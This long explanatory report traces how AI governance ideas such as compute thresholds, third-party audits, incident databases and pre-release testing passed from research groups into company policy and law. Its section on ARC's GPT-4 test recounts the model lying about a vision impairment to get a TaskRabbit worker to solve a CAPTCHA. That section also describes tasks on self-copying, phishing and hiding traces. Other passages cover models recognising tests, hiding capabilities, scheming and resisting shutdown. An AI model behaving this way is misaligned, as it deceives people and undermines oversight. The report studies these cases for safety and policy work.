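# How AI governance ideas moved from think tanks and evaluation nonprofits into company policy and law, 2019 to 2026

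## The organisations involved and how an idea is traced into policy

AI governance consists of the laws, company policies and public institutions meant to steer how artificial intelligence is developed and used. Most governance of the most capable AI models is recent. Since 2023, the leading AI companies have published policies on severe risks, governments have opened institutes to test new models, and California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that cover the developers of the most capable models.

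Researchers at think tanks, university centres and small nonprofits that test AI models described many of these measures before any company or legislature took them up. They often wrote jointly with employees of the companies that the measures would bind. They proposed safety promises that take effect once a model reaches a given capability, legal duties that depend on how much computing power was used to train a model, identity checks on customers who rent computing power, and mandatory reports of serious incidents. It is uncertain how far these researchers caused the policies that followed, because a law can resemble an earlier paper for several reasons.

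### Who proposes and who adopts

Evaluation nonprofits test AI models that they did not build. The best known is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), which began as ARC Evals, a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center. The team announced in September 2023 that it would separate from its parent, and took its present name on 4 December 2023. Its staff test AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, to measure what they can do and whether they might act in ways no human intended. The staff also comment on draft government guidance, and in September 2026 METR's president gave written testimony to the US Senate. METR takes no money from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

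Apollo Research evaluates AI models for scheming, in which a model pursues aims of its own while hiding them from the people in charge of it. In January, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was changing from a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. It had raised money from investors and was building monitoring products to sell.

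Research centres produce papers and policy advice, and most do little testing of their own. Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, founded the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) in 2018. It has been an independent nonprofit since 2021, and its alumni have gone on to work in governments, AI companies and other think tanks. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) has studied the security effects of new technologies since January 2019. In London, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) works on extreme risks such as engineered pandemics and advanced AI, and offers the British government expertise and "extra hands".

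General think tanks worked on other policy subjects before they took up AI. RAND, a nonprofit since 1948, does much of its research under contract to government agencies and other sponsors, and runs four research centres with US federal funding. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), which has worked on defence policy since 2007, describes itself as independent and bipartisan in its *Frequently Asked Questions*. The Carnegie Endowment's *Technology and International Affairs* programme covers AI alongside cyber threats and biotechnology. These organisations have contacts in defence and foreign ministries that a new AI centre would need years to build.

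AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind adopt governance ideas and also help develop them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines a developer as any company that trains a frontier model from scratch or significantly extends what an existing one can do. The definition excludes firms that only build products on someone else's model. This distinction matters in law because a duty on developers may apply to a handful of companies, while a duty on everyone who deploys AI would apply to thousands.

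The government bodies involved are legislatures, ministries, regulators and, since 2023, testing institutes that evaluate advanced models themselves. The main testing institutes are the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Brundage and colleagues credit both with finding safety problems before models were released, which developers then fixed. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose models and has hired METR to advise it on how to assess the risk of losing control of AI.

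### Frontier models, training compute and dangerous capabilities

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. A general-purpose model can perform many kinds of task, unlike a program that only plays chess. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) surveys competing definitions of the frontier and notes that there is no single agreed one. Some critics dismiss the term as hype.

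The choice of definition affects which systems count as frontier models. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defines them as highly capable models that could have capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". The word "could" is deliberate, because many of the recommended precautions have to begin before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Brundage and colleagues (2026) instead include any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A two-year-old model that can help an amateur make a biological weapon is therefore still a frontier model under the 2023 definition, but no longer one under the 2026 definition.

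Neither wording tells a regulator exactly which companies to write to. Anderljung and colleagues conceded that theirs was too imprecise for legal use, and suggested that a very large amount of computation could serve as an initial way to spot the models that matter. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. The unit is the FLOP, or floating point operation, roughly one addition or multiplication. (FLOPS, with a capital S, usually means operations per second and measures the speed of a chip.) If 10,000 chips each performed 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second for 100 days, which is 8.64 million seconds, the total would be

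10,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 8,640,000 = 8.64 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a legal duty applies. It appeals to lawmakers because a company can estimate the figure before training starts, when there is no model to test, from the chips it has booked and the time it plans to run them. An estimate that assumes the chips run at top speed will be higher than the actual count, because real chips run slower.

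Compute is still only a proxy for capability. Anderljung and colleagues noted that better data or new algorithms can produce a leading model with less of it. The gap between compute and capability has since become more apparent. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that gains increasingly come from techniques developers apply after initial training, including letting a model compute for longer before it answers. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sets no fixed compute threshold and defines frontier AI by capability alone.

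Measuring capability directly is the job of a dangerous-capability evaluation. Anderljung and colleagues gave four examples of what such a test might look for:

- helping a non-expert design and make new biological or chemical weapons
- producing persuasive disinformation tailored to individuals
- carrying out cyberattacks that could cause catastrophic harm
- evading human control through deception

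*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a similar list but adds AI research and development. The concern is that a model could speed up the creation of its successors.

An evaluator starts with a harm and identifies the steps an attacker would find difficult. The evaluator then turns those steps into tasks that are safe to run and tries to get the model's best performance on them, because a model that underperforms or is badly instructed would look safer than it is. In an uplift study, a common design, some volunteers attempt a task with the model's help while others have only a resource such as the internet. The difference between their results measures the model's contribution.

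A model that completes a dangerous task in testing has the capability, but failure doesn't show that the capability is absent, because the evaluator may have asked in the wrong way. The Singapore document therefore treats the worst behaviour found in testing as a lower bound on the harm a model could do, and concludes that current tests are insufficient to rule out any given harmful capability. Bengio and colleagues add that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which could hide a capability until after release. Any policy that makes safeguards depend on test results can therefore miss a dangerous capability.

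Evaluation is also a narrower activity than auditing. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluate" to mean measuring or analysing the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it, and "verify" to mean checking a particular claim, such as a company's figure for its training compute. An audit may do both, and aims to give outsiders justified confidence in the result. A third-party evaluation is done by a body that did not build the model.

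An if-then commitment links test results to a company's decisions. It is a promise that if a model has a certain capability, the company will have certain safeguards in place before developing it further or releasing it. For instance, a company might promise not to release a model that can help amateurs make a biological weapon until the model's filters can withstand determined attempts to bypass them. Safety frameworks, the documents that set out how a developer will manage severe risks, typically consist of such commitments. Anthropic calls its own a responsible scaling policy, or RSP.

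### Four questions to ask of an idea

Organisations that depend on grants and donations have reason to describe themselves as influential. RAND states that its research has informed "countless policies". METR writes that it prototyped a way for developers to match safeguards to measured capabilities, and that many developers later adopted policies based on the idea. These claims may well be true, but they need checking against other evidence.

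Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a researcher at a university centre publishes a paper proposing that every company with a frontier model hold a shutdown drill twice a year. Staff would have to cut all access to the model within 60 minutes, with an outside observer in the room, and publish the time they took. Three years later, a country passes a law that requires one drill a year, keeps the 60-minute limit, and has companies send their results to a regulator in confidence. The centre lists the law among its achievements.

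In this report, the originator of an idea is the person or body that first set it out in a form others could adopt. By that test, the researcher originated this one. Fire brigades and nuclear plants held drills long before, and a search might also turn up an old blog post in which an engineer remarked that AI companies ought to practise turning things off, but the engineer did not specify an interval, a time limit or a responsible party. The researcher would not be the originator if one of the companies had already been running such drills and had described them to the researcher. In that case, the paper would have recorded an industry practice, and the law would have made compulsory what at least one firm was already doing.

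Comparing the adopted text with the proposal shows how much of the idea survived. In this case, the adopted text kept the drill and the 60-minute limit, halved the frequency, and dropped the observer and the publication of results. Small arbitrary details are the best evidence of borrowing. Any legislator might think of a drill, but 60 minutes is no more natural a limit than 45 or 90, so its presence in both texts suggests that one drew on the other or that both had a common source. The omissions can matter more than the borrowings because, without an observer or published results, a company assesses its own drill and only the regulator learns the result, which may defeat the researcher's purpose.

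An idea can reach policy by several routes. A legislator's aide may read a paper, a research centre may submit it to a public consultation, or a co-author may take a job at the ministry and draft the clause. These routes leave different traces. Consultation replies are often public, and METR posts its own on its website. Informal help to officials, which CLTR offers in London, may leave no citation. A history built only from footnotes will therefore give too much credit to people who publish and too little to those who advise officials informally.

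Whether a measure would have been adopted anyway is always a judgement, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the researcher had stayed silent. The judgement rests on rival proposals, similar rules in other industries, the timing of events, and whether countries where the researcher had no contacts did the same thing. If, six months before the vote, a company had needed nine hours to switch off a malfunctioning model, newspapers had covered it for weeks, and two other institutes had separately called for rehearsals, some law on drills would have been likely with or without the paper. The paper's contribution would probably have been the 60-minute limit, and perhaps a few months' head start, because a workable text was ready when politicians wanted one.

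The four answers can conflict. A policy text can closely match a source that made little difference, if other groups were about to propose the same rule. A paper can also change what officials worry about without leaving any recognisable wording in the law.

### Degrees of adoption

An idea is adopted, in the strict sense, when a company policy, an executive order or a law includes it, whether or not anyone later enforces it. People often claim influence for ideas that have not got that far, and sometimes for ideas that have gone well beyond it, so it helps to know what stage an idea has reached.

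A minister's speech praising shutdown drills shows that the idea has reached a government, and it may give officials permission to work on it, but it binds nobody and falls short of adoption. A company that promises to hold drills has adopted the idea, and its employees, customers and critics can hold it to the promise. But the company can rewrite the promise by itself, perhaps just when a drill would delay a product. An executive order, a president's directive to government agencies, carries more force, though a successor can quickly revoke it. A law also binds firms that made no promise, and undoing it normally takes another vote.

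Even then the drills may not happen. The regulator needs staff who read the results and notice when a company has sent none, and it needs the power to impose a penalty. A statute with no inspectors might have less effect than a voluntary policy that a company's own engineers take seriously. The wording of a law is therefore weak evidence of its effect until there is some record of enforcement.

In 2023, Anderljung and colleagues called self-regulation by industry an important first step but thought it unlikely to be enough. The options they considered for governments included an authority with the power to punish non-compliance and a licence requirement for frontier models. Bengio and colleagues counted 12 companies that had published or updated safety frameworks during 2025. They found that by early 2026 most measures to manage risk were still voluntary, though a few jurisdictions had begun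 to turn some of them into legal requirements.

The stages also affect one another. Brundage and colleagues argue that early norms about access, testing and disclosure work as "soft law" and shape what formal oversight can later realistically require. A company that has held drills for two years would struggle to convince a legislature that drills are impossible. But the company can press for a law that requires no more than it already does, so a weak voluntary version of an idea may limit what the law later requires.

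## 2019 to 2022: proposals written before ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and it gained over a million users within five days. Lawmakers and regulators rushed to write rules for AI during the following year, Time (2023) reported. Some of the ideas they turned to were already in print. Between 2018 and 2021, researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, universities and nonprofits had explained how to measure training compute, how outsiders might audit AI companies, how developers could share records of failures, and what governments should monitor. Most of these texts were much less precise than the later laws, and several contained few or no recommendations for governments.

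### Training compute as a measure

In May 2018, *AI and compute*, by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI, estimated that the computation used in the largest AI training runs had grown more than 300,000-fold since 2012, doubling every 3.4 months. If it had doubled every two years, the pace of Moore's law for computer chips, it would have grown only sevenfold. Hernandez belonged to OpenAI's Foresight team and had earlier worked on forecasting methods at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety research, according to 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress*.

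Amodei and Hernandez reasoned that AI progress depends on algorithms, data and compute, and that only compute is easy to measure. They measured the compute used to train a single model because a company's total stock of chips is a poorer guide to how powerful its best model is.

They had two methods. If a paper described a model fully, they counted the additions and multiplications for each training example and multiplied by the number of examples processed. Otherwise they worked from the hardware, usually assuming that the chips ran at a third of their top speed. AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, trained for about 5.5 days (475,200 seconds) on two chips, each with a top speed of 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> operations a second. The hardware method gives

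2 × 1.58 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 475,200 × 0.33 ≈ 5.0 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP.

The direct count came to about 4.7 × 10<sup>17</sup>. Amodei and Hernandez aimed only to be accurate within a factor of two or three. That is accurate enough to show a 300,000-fold trend, but a company's legal duties could depend on a much smaller difference.

The analysis recommended considering more funding for academic research and mentioned an earlier suggestion to NIST, the US standards agency, for shared computing clusters on which academia and industry could assess the safety of AI systems. It did not propose a compute threshold, but policymakers could later use the quantity it measured and its method, which outsiders could repeat from published details. By July 2018, *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018) was already working out what would follow if experiments kept growing so fast, and CSET's *AI and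 Compute* later started from OpenAI's figures.

### Licensed private regulators

*Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) argued that public agencies could not keep up with AI by writing detailed rules. Jack Clark was then OpenAI's policy director, and Gillian Hadfield was a University of Toronto professor who also had a post at OpenAI. To show the difference in resources, they noted that Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017, while the entire US National Science Foundation spent about $6 billion. They also thought self-regulation was inadequate, because companies that write their own rules are not formally accountable to the public.

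Their alternative was a market in which private bodies regulate companies and the government regulates the private bodies. They worked it through for commercial drones, whose image-recognition software an attacker can fool with tiny changes to what the drone sees:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum rate of successful attacks, and leaves the method open.
2. Companies and nonprofits apply for a licence to regulate. Each has to show that its methods would achieve the outcome, and the government licenses several of them.
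3. A law obliges drone companies to buy the services of a licensed regulator. A company can choose its regulator and switch to another, but it cannot go without one.
4. The regulator writes the detailed rules and enforces them. It might test each drone's software against attacks that it keeps secret from the manufacturer, demand changes, or impose fines.
5. The government audits the regulators, perhaps by trying to fool some drones itself, and can suspend or revoke the licence of any regulator that falls short.

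The regulators compete on cost and efficiency but are not supposed to compete on safety, since all of them must reach the same outcome. Clark and Hadfield hoped that safety researchers would leave AI companies to found regulators, because they could profit from finding cheaper ways to make a drone hard to fool.

One worry is that companies will choose the most lenient regulator, as had happened in finance. From the 1970s, bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds, and US financial rules relied on those ratings even though nobody in government properly supervised the agencies. Many mortgage securities kept top ratings until the 2008 crisis. Clark and Hadfield also studied the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which happened after the US aviation regulator had delegated safety checks to manufacturers for years. One of the regulator's inspectors was responsible for nearly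 400 people doing these checks but reviewed the work of only nine of them in a year. Clark and Hadfield concluded that private regulators need to be independent of the companies they regulate, and that governments need the staff and money to supervise those regulators.

Their more hopeful precedents matched the proposal only in part. Under an international scheme for medical devices, manufacturers pay a private auditor whose report five countries accept, but governments still set the standards. Participation grew from 222 manufacturers in January 2017 to 2,711 in August 2018. In England and Wales, nine approved bodies regulate lawyers, but most cover a particular professional title, such as solicitor or barrister, so a lawyer cannot easily switch regulators. The regulators have also changed their methods little.

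Clark and Hadfield also warned that competition would be hard to sustain if only two or three companies built a given type of AI. Many firms make or fly drones, but only a handful train frontier models, so the design is least suited to frontier development, which later became governments' main worry about the industry.

No government had created such a market for AI by the end of 2022. The idea's originators remained its main proponents and restated it in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). California's 2026 verification law includes a related role for government-approved private auditors.

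### Ways to check a company's claims

Clark and Hadfield also joined 57 others in writing *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2020), a much broader report that grew out of a workshop in April 2019. It noted that more than 80 AI organisations had published ethical principles, but that outsiders often had no way to tell whether a company kept to them.

Ten of the 59 authors listed OpenAI as an affiliation, including the first author, Miles Brundage, who later led *Frontier AI Auditing*. Five were at Google and one at Intel. Most of the others worked at universities or at policy organisations such as CSET, CNAS and RAND. They included Allan Dafoe of GovAI, Markus Anderljung, who went on to lead *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Yoshua Bengio, who later led the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The report is hard to class as either an outside or an industry proposal because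 so many of its authors were company employees.

Third-party auditing was the first of its ten recommendations. An auditor would get secure access to a company's confidential information and check whether its claims about safety, security, privacy and fairness were accurate. Brundage and colleagues described four possible arrangements:

- an independent body with government-backed power to impose sanctions
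- auditing inside a government, with several agencies involved
- one or more private expert organisations
- an internal audit, after which the company publishes some or all of the results

The paper recommended only that a coalition create a task force to research the options, without choosing among them. Nobody had yet established best practices for auditing AI, and it was unclear whether developers or taxpayers should pay. The recommendation gave legislators no rules to copy on which companies must be audited, how often, or what happens to one that fails.

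The report's proposal on AI incidents was more detailed. It defined an incident as undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes harm or could do so. Disclosing an incident embarrasses the company but helps its competitors, who can learn from it. Brundage and colleagues therefore wanted a neutral third party to collect reports under a non-disclosure agreement and remove the company's name before sharing them. Taking part would be voluntary, but they expected that the experience could inform later government requirements. California and New York later passed laws that require developers to report some incidents.

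Brundage and colleagues were more cautious about compute than OpenAI had been in its analysis two years earlier. Chips can do arithmetic at different levels of numerical precision, so operations are not always comparable, and a lab that starts from an existing model has to decide whether to count that model's compute. They asked one or more labs to account for a single project in great detail, and declined to call for comprehensive reporting by everyone. If a company had far more computing power than its reported work needed, they wrote, an auditor could ask what the rest was for. They also noted that cloud providers already ran know-your-customer checks, and suggested extending these to cover the misuse of AI.

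### An incident database modelled on aviation

When that report came out, the Partnership on AI was already building a pilot database of incidents. Technology companies fund the partnership, and its board is split between corporate and nonprofit members. Sean McGregor, who worked for the XPRIZE Foundation and the chip company Syntiant, led the project. *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (McGregor, 2020) introduced the AI Incident Database in November 2020.

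The model was commercial aviation, where an accident involves substantial damage or loss of life, and an incident is an event that makes an accident much more likely, such as a small cockpit fire that the crew quickly put out. Investigators study both, and a shared database lets others search the findings by aircraft, weather or phase of flight. Deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, which McGregor partly credited to this practice. A second model was cybersecurity's public list of known software vulnerabilities, which gives each one its own number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw.

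Several people already kept lists of AI failures in online documents. McGregor created a searchable archive that gave each incident a permanent number. It opened with more than 1,000 reports, mostly press and academic articles, and often had several on the same incident. Incident 3, the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, had 18. A company planning a translation feature could search the archive and find the case of a man who was arrested after "good morning" was mistranslated as "attack them".

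Unlike the aviation records it was modeled on, which draw on flight data and expert investigations, the AI database depends on what journalists and others have already made public. Failures that companies keep to themselves never appear in it, so it cannot show how common failures are. Filling that gap would require either the confidential channel that Brundage and colleagues had described or a legal duty to report.

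The database got further before 2023 than any other idea in this group because it did not need a government's help. It has kept growing since, and by September 2024 it held over 3,300 reports, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025) reports downloading 874 separate incidents in January 2025.

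### Government monitoring of AI

By 2021 Clark had left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic. That August, he and Jess Whittlestone, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. They argued that governments should measure AI routinely, as they measure inflation or road traffic, because convening experts was too slow and haphazard.

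Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to measure some AI systems already in use. In 2018 the academic project Gender Shades found that commercial facial-analysis products performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and in 2019 NIST found demographic disparities after testing more than a hundred facial recognition systems. Both were periodic audits, and Whittlestone and Clark wanted such results produced continuously. Governments would also track research: which topics scientists were publishing on, how fast scores on standard tests were rising, and how much data, money and compute new systems required. They suggested that watching where companies used large amounts of compute could give early warning of who was likely to build highly capable models. Compute thresholds were later based on similar reasoning, but Whittlestone and Clark did not propose that using a particular amount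 of compute should trigger any duty.

Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to do much of this with their own staff, who would understand what policymakers needed and could advise other departments. Universities and contractors could take on specialised work, but the government should set the objectives and keep the core datasets. The results would help officials check whether products complied with regulation, direct research funding, compare countries and spot new risks early. The paper listed eight pilot projects, one of them a national record of AI harms similar to McGregor's database. Whittlestone and Clark left the budget and the choice of agency open until they had talked to policymakers.

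The 2021 plan also ruled out privileged access to companies' internal systems, so governments would examine only what any customer could buy. The state testing institutes that opened from 2023 employ technical staff inside government, as the plan recommended, but they have also tested models before release, which goes well beyond the access it envisaged.

### Attention before November 2022

At least some people in government listened to these ideas before ChatGPT. In April 2018, Jack Clark told a House subcommittee that AI measurement and forecasting was one of three areas to focus on (*Written Testimony of Jack Clark*, Clark 2018). He testified to the House Science Committee the following year (Clark 2019). Two months before ChatGPT, he urged a Senate committee to support testing and experimental infrastructure (Clark 2022), and by then he was also a member of the US National AI Advisory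 Committee. In Britain, Matt Clifford, who would help organise the government's AI Safety Summit in 2023, commented on a draft of the monitoring paper and interviewed both authors on a podcast.

Much of this attention leads back to Clark, who co-wrote three of the texts described here and helped with OpenAI's compute analysis. The invitations to testify are good evidence that legislators wanted to hear from OpenAI and Anthropic, but weaker evidence that they had taken up any particular proposal.

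There is little sign of adoption in the strict sense before 2023. That year Anthropic was still asking for a larger NIST budget in *An AI Policy Tool for Today*. In the accompanying memo, it recommended a $15 million increase for the agency's AI programmes, citing in support a paper that Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote with Whittlestone.

The proposals also contained little that was ready for governments to adopt, so official neglect is only part of the explanation. Only the last of the ten recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* was addressed specifically to government bodies, and it was to fund computing power for academics. The monitoring paper proposed pilot projects. Regulatory markets would have needed a new statute and probably a new agency, and even the people who proposed them asked governments and industry only to begin exploring the idea.

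ChatGPT increased the demand for proposals. *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024) describes how organisations concerned with frontier AI saw a policy window, a period when politicians are unusually open to new ideas, and worked hard to use it. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that the British government changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis. Whittlestone and Clark had predicted that, without monitoring, new products would surprise policymakers and lead to hurried lawmaking.

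Still, governments did not adopt every proposal. The first item on Whittlestone and Clark's list was continuous analysis of systems already in use. According to *AI's Measurement Trap* (Gasser et al., 2026), NIST reported in March 2026 that testing before release had become increasingly sophisticated while monitoring after release remained underdeveloped.

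## 2023 to 2025: a nonprofit tests GPT-4 before release, and outside testing spreads

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues proposed a task force to work out who should audit AI companies and on what terms. Neither question was settled when outside testing of unreleased models for dangerous abilities began about three years later. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it let a team at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), the nonprofit where METR started, test early versions. Such tests later became routine at OpenAI but were less regular at other companies. Through 2025, the companies still decided whom to invite, how much access to give and, in many cases, what the testers could publish.

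### ARC's test of GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and asked more than 50 outside experts to help find its flaws, a process known as red teaming. Some of them checked whether it could help someone acquire a chemical or nuclear weapon. ARC studied a more speculative risk, that a model might gather resources and copy itself without human help. OpenAI explained in its *GPT-4 System Card*, a report on the model's risks and safeguards, that this was a concern because having more resources and avoiding interference would help a system pursue most goals.

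GPT-4 only produces text, so ARC wrote a simple program to turn it into an agent. The program ran the code that the model wrote and returned the output, and it let the model reason in writing and pass work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether this program, starting on a cloud server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up further copies and make itself more robust. The tasks included:

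- carrying out a phishing attack on a particular person
- installing a freely available language model on another server
- drawing up a sensible overall plan and spotting the weak points in its own situation
- hiding its traces on the server it was using
- hiring people for simple jobs through the website TaskRabbit

In the best-known example, GPT-4 messaged a TaskRabbit worker for help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to write out its reasoning, and it wrote that it should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle. OpenAI published this as an illustration and gave no success rate, so it is evidence that GPT-4 could produce a useful lie at one step, but much weaker evidence that it could carry out the whole sequence.

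ARC found the versions of GPT-4 it tested ineffective at copying themselves, acquiring resources and avoiding shutdown. OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was "probably not yet capable" of replicating and gathering resources by itself. But ARC never had access to the final version, which could take in longer texts and sometimes solved problems better. Both improvements were relevant to the earlier versions' limitations. ARC also could not fine-tune the model, or train it further on these kinds of tasks. OpenAI released GPT-4 even though it wrote that ARC would need to test the final version and do its own fine-tuning before anyone could judge these risks reliably.

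In 2024, ARC's evaluators, by then renamed METR, wrote in *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* that they should not be considered to have audited GPT-4 or Claude, the Anthropic model they had also tested. They described both tests as informal pilots or research collaborations. A non-disclosure agreement covered the work, and the team had no right or duty to tell outsiders what it found, so it could have warned OpenAI, but not the public, if GPT-4 had done alarmingly well. Nobody had formally agreed that the results would affect the release.

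The team turned the pilot into a more systematic method. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) tested four agents on twelve tasks. They used the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" for the ability to gain resources, self-copy and adapt to new obstacles. In their summary, *ARC Evals new report*, they judged it highly unlikely that casual users could get these versions of GPT-4 or Claude close to that level without fine-tuning. They also reported that fine-tuning by the companies for unrelated purposes could significantly improve the relevant skills, which made the team's lack of access to GPT-4's final version look more serious.

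ARC Evals acknowledged in *Managing risks of our own work* that a description of its GPT-4 experiment had inspired the creator of Auto-GPT, a program that lets a language model act as an agent.

### Where test results should enter decisions

Two months after GPT-4's release, *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) explained what such tests were for. The paper, written by people at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and several research centres, cited ARC's experiment as early work in the field. It focused on harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

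They separated dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model could cause such harm, from alignment evaluations, which test whether it would tend to. Alignment evaluations check whether a model pursues goals nobody gave it, resists shutdown, or gives in to a malicious user. ARC's experiment mainly tested capability, because the testers set the tasks.

Shevlane and colleagues expected alignment to be harder to test than capabilities. A model may behave well in every setting the testers try and badly in another, and one that recognises a test might behave well on purpose. A chatbot's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do if it had a real chance to prevent it. They therefore suggested that developers treat a model as highly dangerous by default if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm if it were misused or misaligned.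 Releasing such a model would require very strong safeguards against misuse and very strong evidence of alignment.

The paper's most practical contribution was to say when results should matter:

- **Before and during training.** Developers would test smaller or earlier models to forecast the risks of the next one, then test the new model at regular intervals. A worrying result could lead them to delay or pause the run, change the training method, or train a weaker model.
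- **Before release.** Results would help decide whether to release the model and with what restrictions. An industry standard or regulation could set a minimum testing period, including the time outsiders get.
- **After release.** Testing would continue, because users find new uses and developers update their models. Even use inside the company, such as helping its engineers write code, could require testing first.

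Shevlane and colleagues wanted developers to test their own models, give outside researchers access to them, and submit to independent audits. They suggested that governments could make external audits mandatory for highly capable models, and that a risky training run might eventually need an auditor's or regulator's approval. They did not specify a test result at which a developer would have to stop, which developers later tried to do in responsible scaling policies.

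They also warned against trusting the tests too much. Many months after GPT-3 was built, researchers found a way of prompting it that significantly improved its performance, so an early test could have missed what the model could do. Developers might also train models to pass known tests, much as Volkswagen had gamed emissions checks, so the paper suggested that auditors keep some tests private.

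### The White House commitments

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the US government. They agreed to test their systems before release, partly through independent experts, according to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*. The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), listed subjects that deserved significant attention, including weapons, cyberattacks, bias and models' ability to "self-replicate".

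The last item, self-copying, is the best clue to where the list came from. Officials could have taken weapons and cyberattacks from any national security briefing, but self-copying was a more specific concern. ARC had tested GPT-4 for it, and Shevlane and colleagues had included "self-proliferation" in their table of dangerous capabilities. It is unclear from the wording alone who passed the idea on. It could have come through the companies themselves, since three of the signatories, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, employed co-authors of that paper.

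The commitments left out much of the 2023 paper's procedure. They set no minimum testing period or level of access, and they did not say what a company must do after a bad result. A company could satisfy the call for "independent domain experts" by hiring a few specialists for red teaming. The commitments also covered only models more powerful than any already released, including GPT-4. Under a literal reading, a company that stayed slightly behind the leader would never have had to test anything. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the scope to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024.

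Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for public evidence that the 16 companies had kept their commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items and scored each company on what it had disclosed by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed red teaming in all the risk areas the commitments named. A low score may reflect secrecy more than inaction, since most of the commitments did not require publication. But the White House had created no way to monitor the companies, so outsiders had little evidence beyond these disclosures. Wang and colleagues also could not tell how much of the behaviour they credited would have happened without the commitments.

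### A gap, then regular testing

The commitments did not keep METR's access going. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists evaluations by date, with none between the GPT-4 and Claude entry of March 2023 and a report on GPT-4o in August 2024, almost 17 months later. In 2024, *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, by the critic behind the blog AI Lab Watch, drew attention to the gap. The critic wrote that many people in AI safety wrongly believed METR had standing access to unreleased models.

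The post also explained why red teaming was a poor substitute. A red-teaming expert might spend about 10 hours with a model, by the critic's rough estimate, while an evaluation organisation might spend 10,000 hours developing its tests. A company could invite a dozen chemists to chat with its model and truthfully report external testing, even though nobody had measured the model's abilities in a way that allowed comparison with the next model.

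Google DeepMind had done more outside testing than the critic first realised. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it gave outside groups access to a February 2024 version of the model for several weeks and let them turn off its safety filters. Google paid the groups, some of which worked full time and others one to three days a week. They had "black-box" access, meaning they could send inputs and read outputs but not examine the model's inner workings.

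Commenters on the post gave some practical reasons for the lapse. One who had worked on the Anthropic tests recalled that the company was rebuilding its systems at the time, which made it hard to keep the model available, and that both organisations kept changing their contact people. Another said they had heard from someone at an AI company that outside evaluators were slow and worse than the company's own staff at drawing out a model's abilities. The companies may also have given the work low priority.

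Testing picked up from August 2024. By the end of 2025, METR had listed nine more evaluations in partnership with developers: six on OpenAI models, two on Anthropic models and one that covered both. It also listed three evaluations of models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, done without the companies' involvement. Not all of the partnered evaluations were tests before release. GPT-4o had been on the market since May when METR published its report on the model.

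OpenAI began to include more outside testing in its system cards. It wrote in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* that the card for its o1 model reported Apollo Research's tests for scheming and METR's tests of autonomy and AI research skills. For o3, released in April 2025, OpenAI gave METR, Apollo and the security firm Pattern Labs both early versions and final candidates. It also gave the US and UK government institutes early access.

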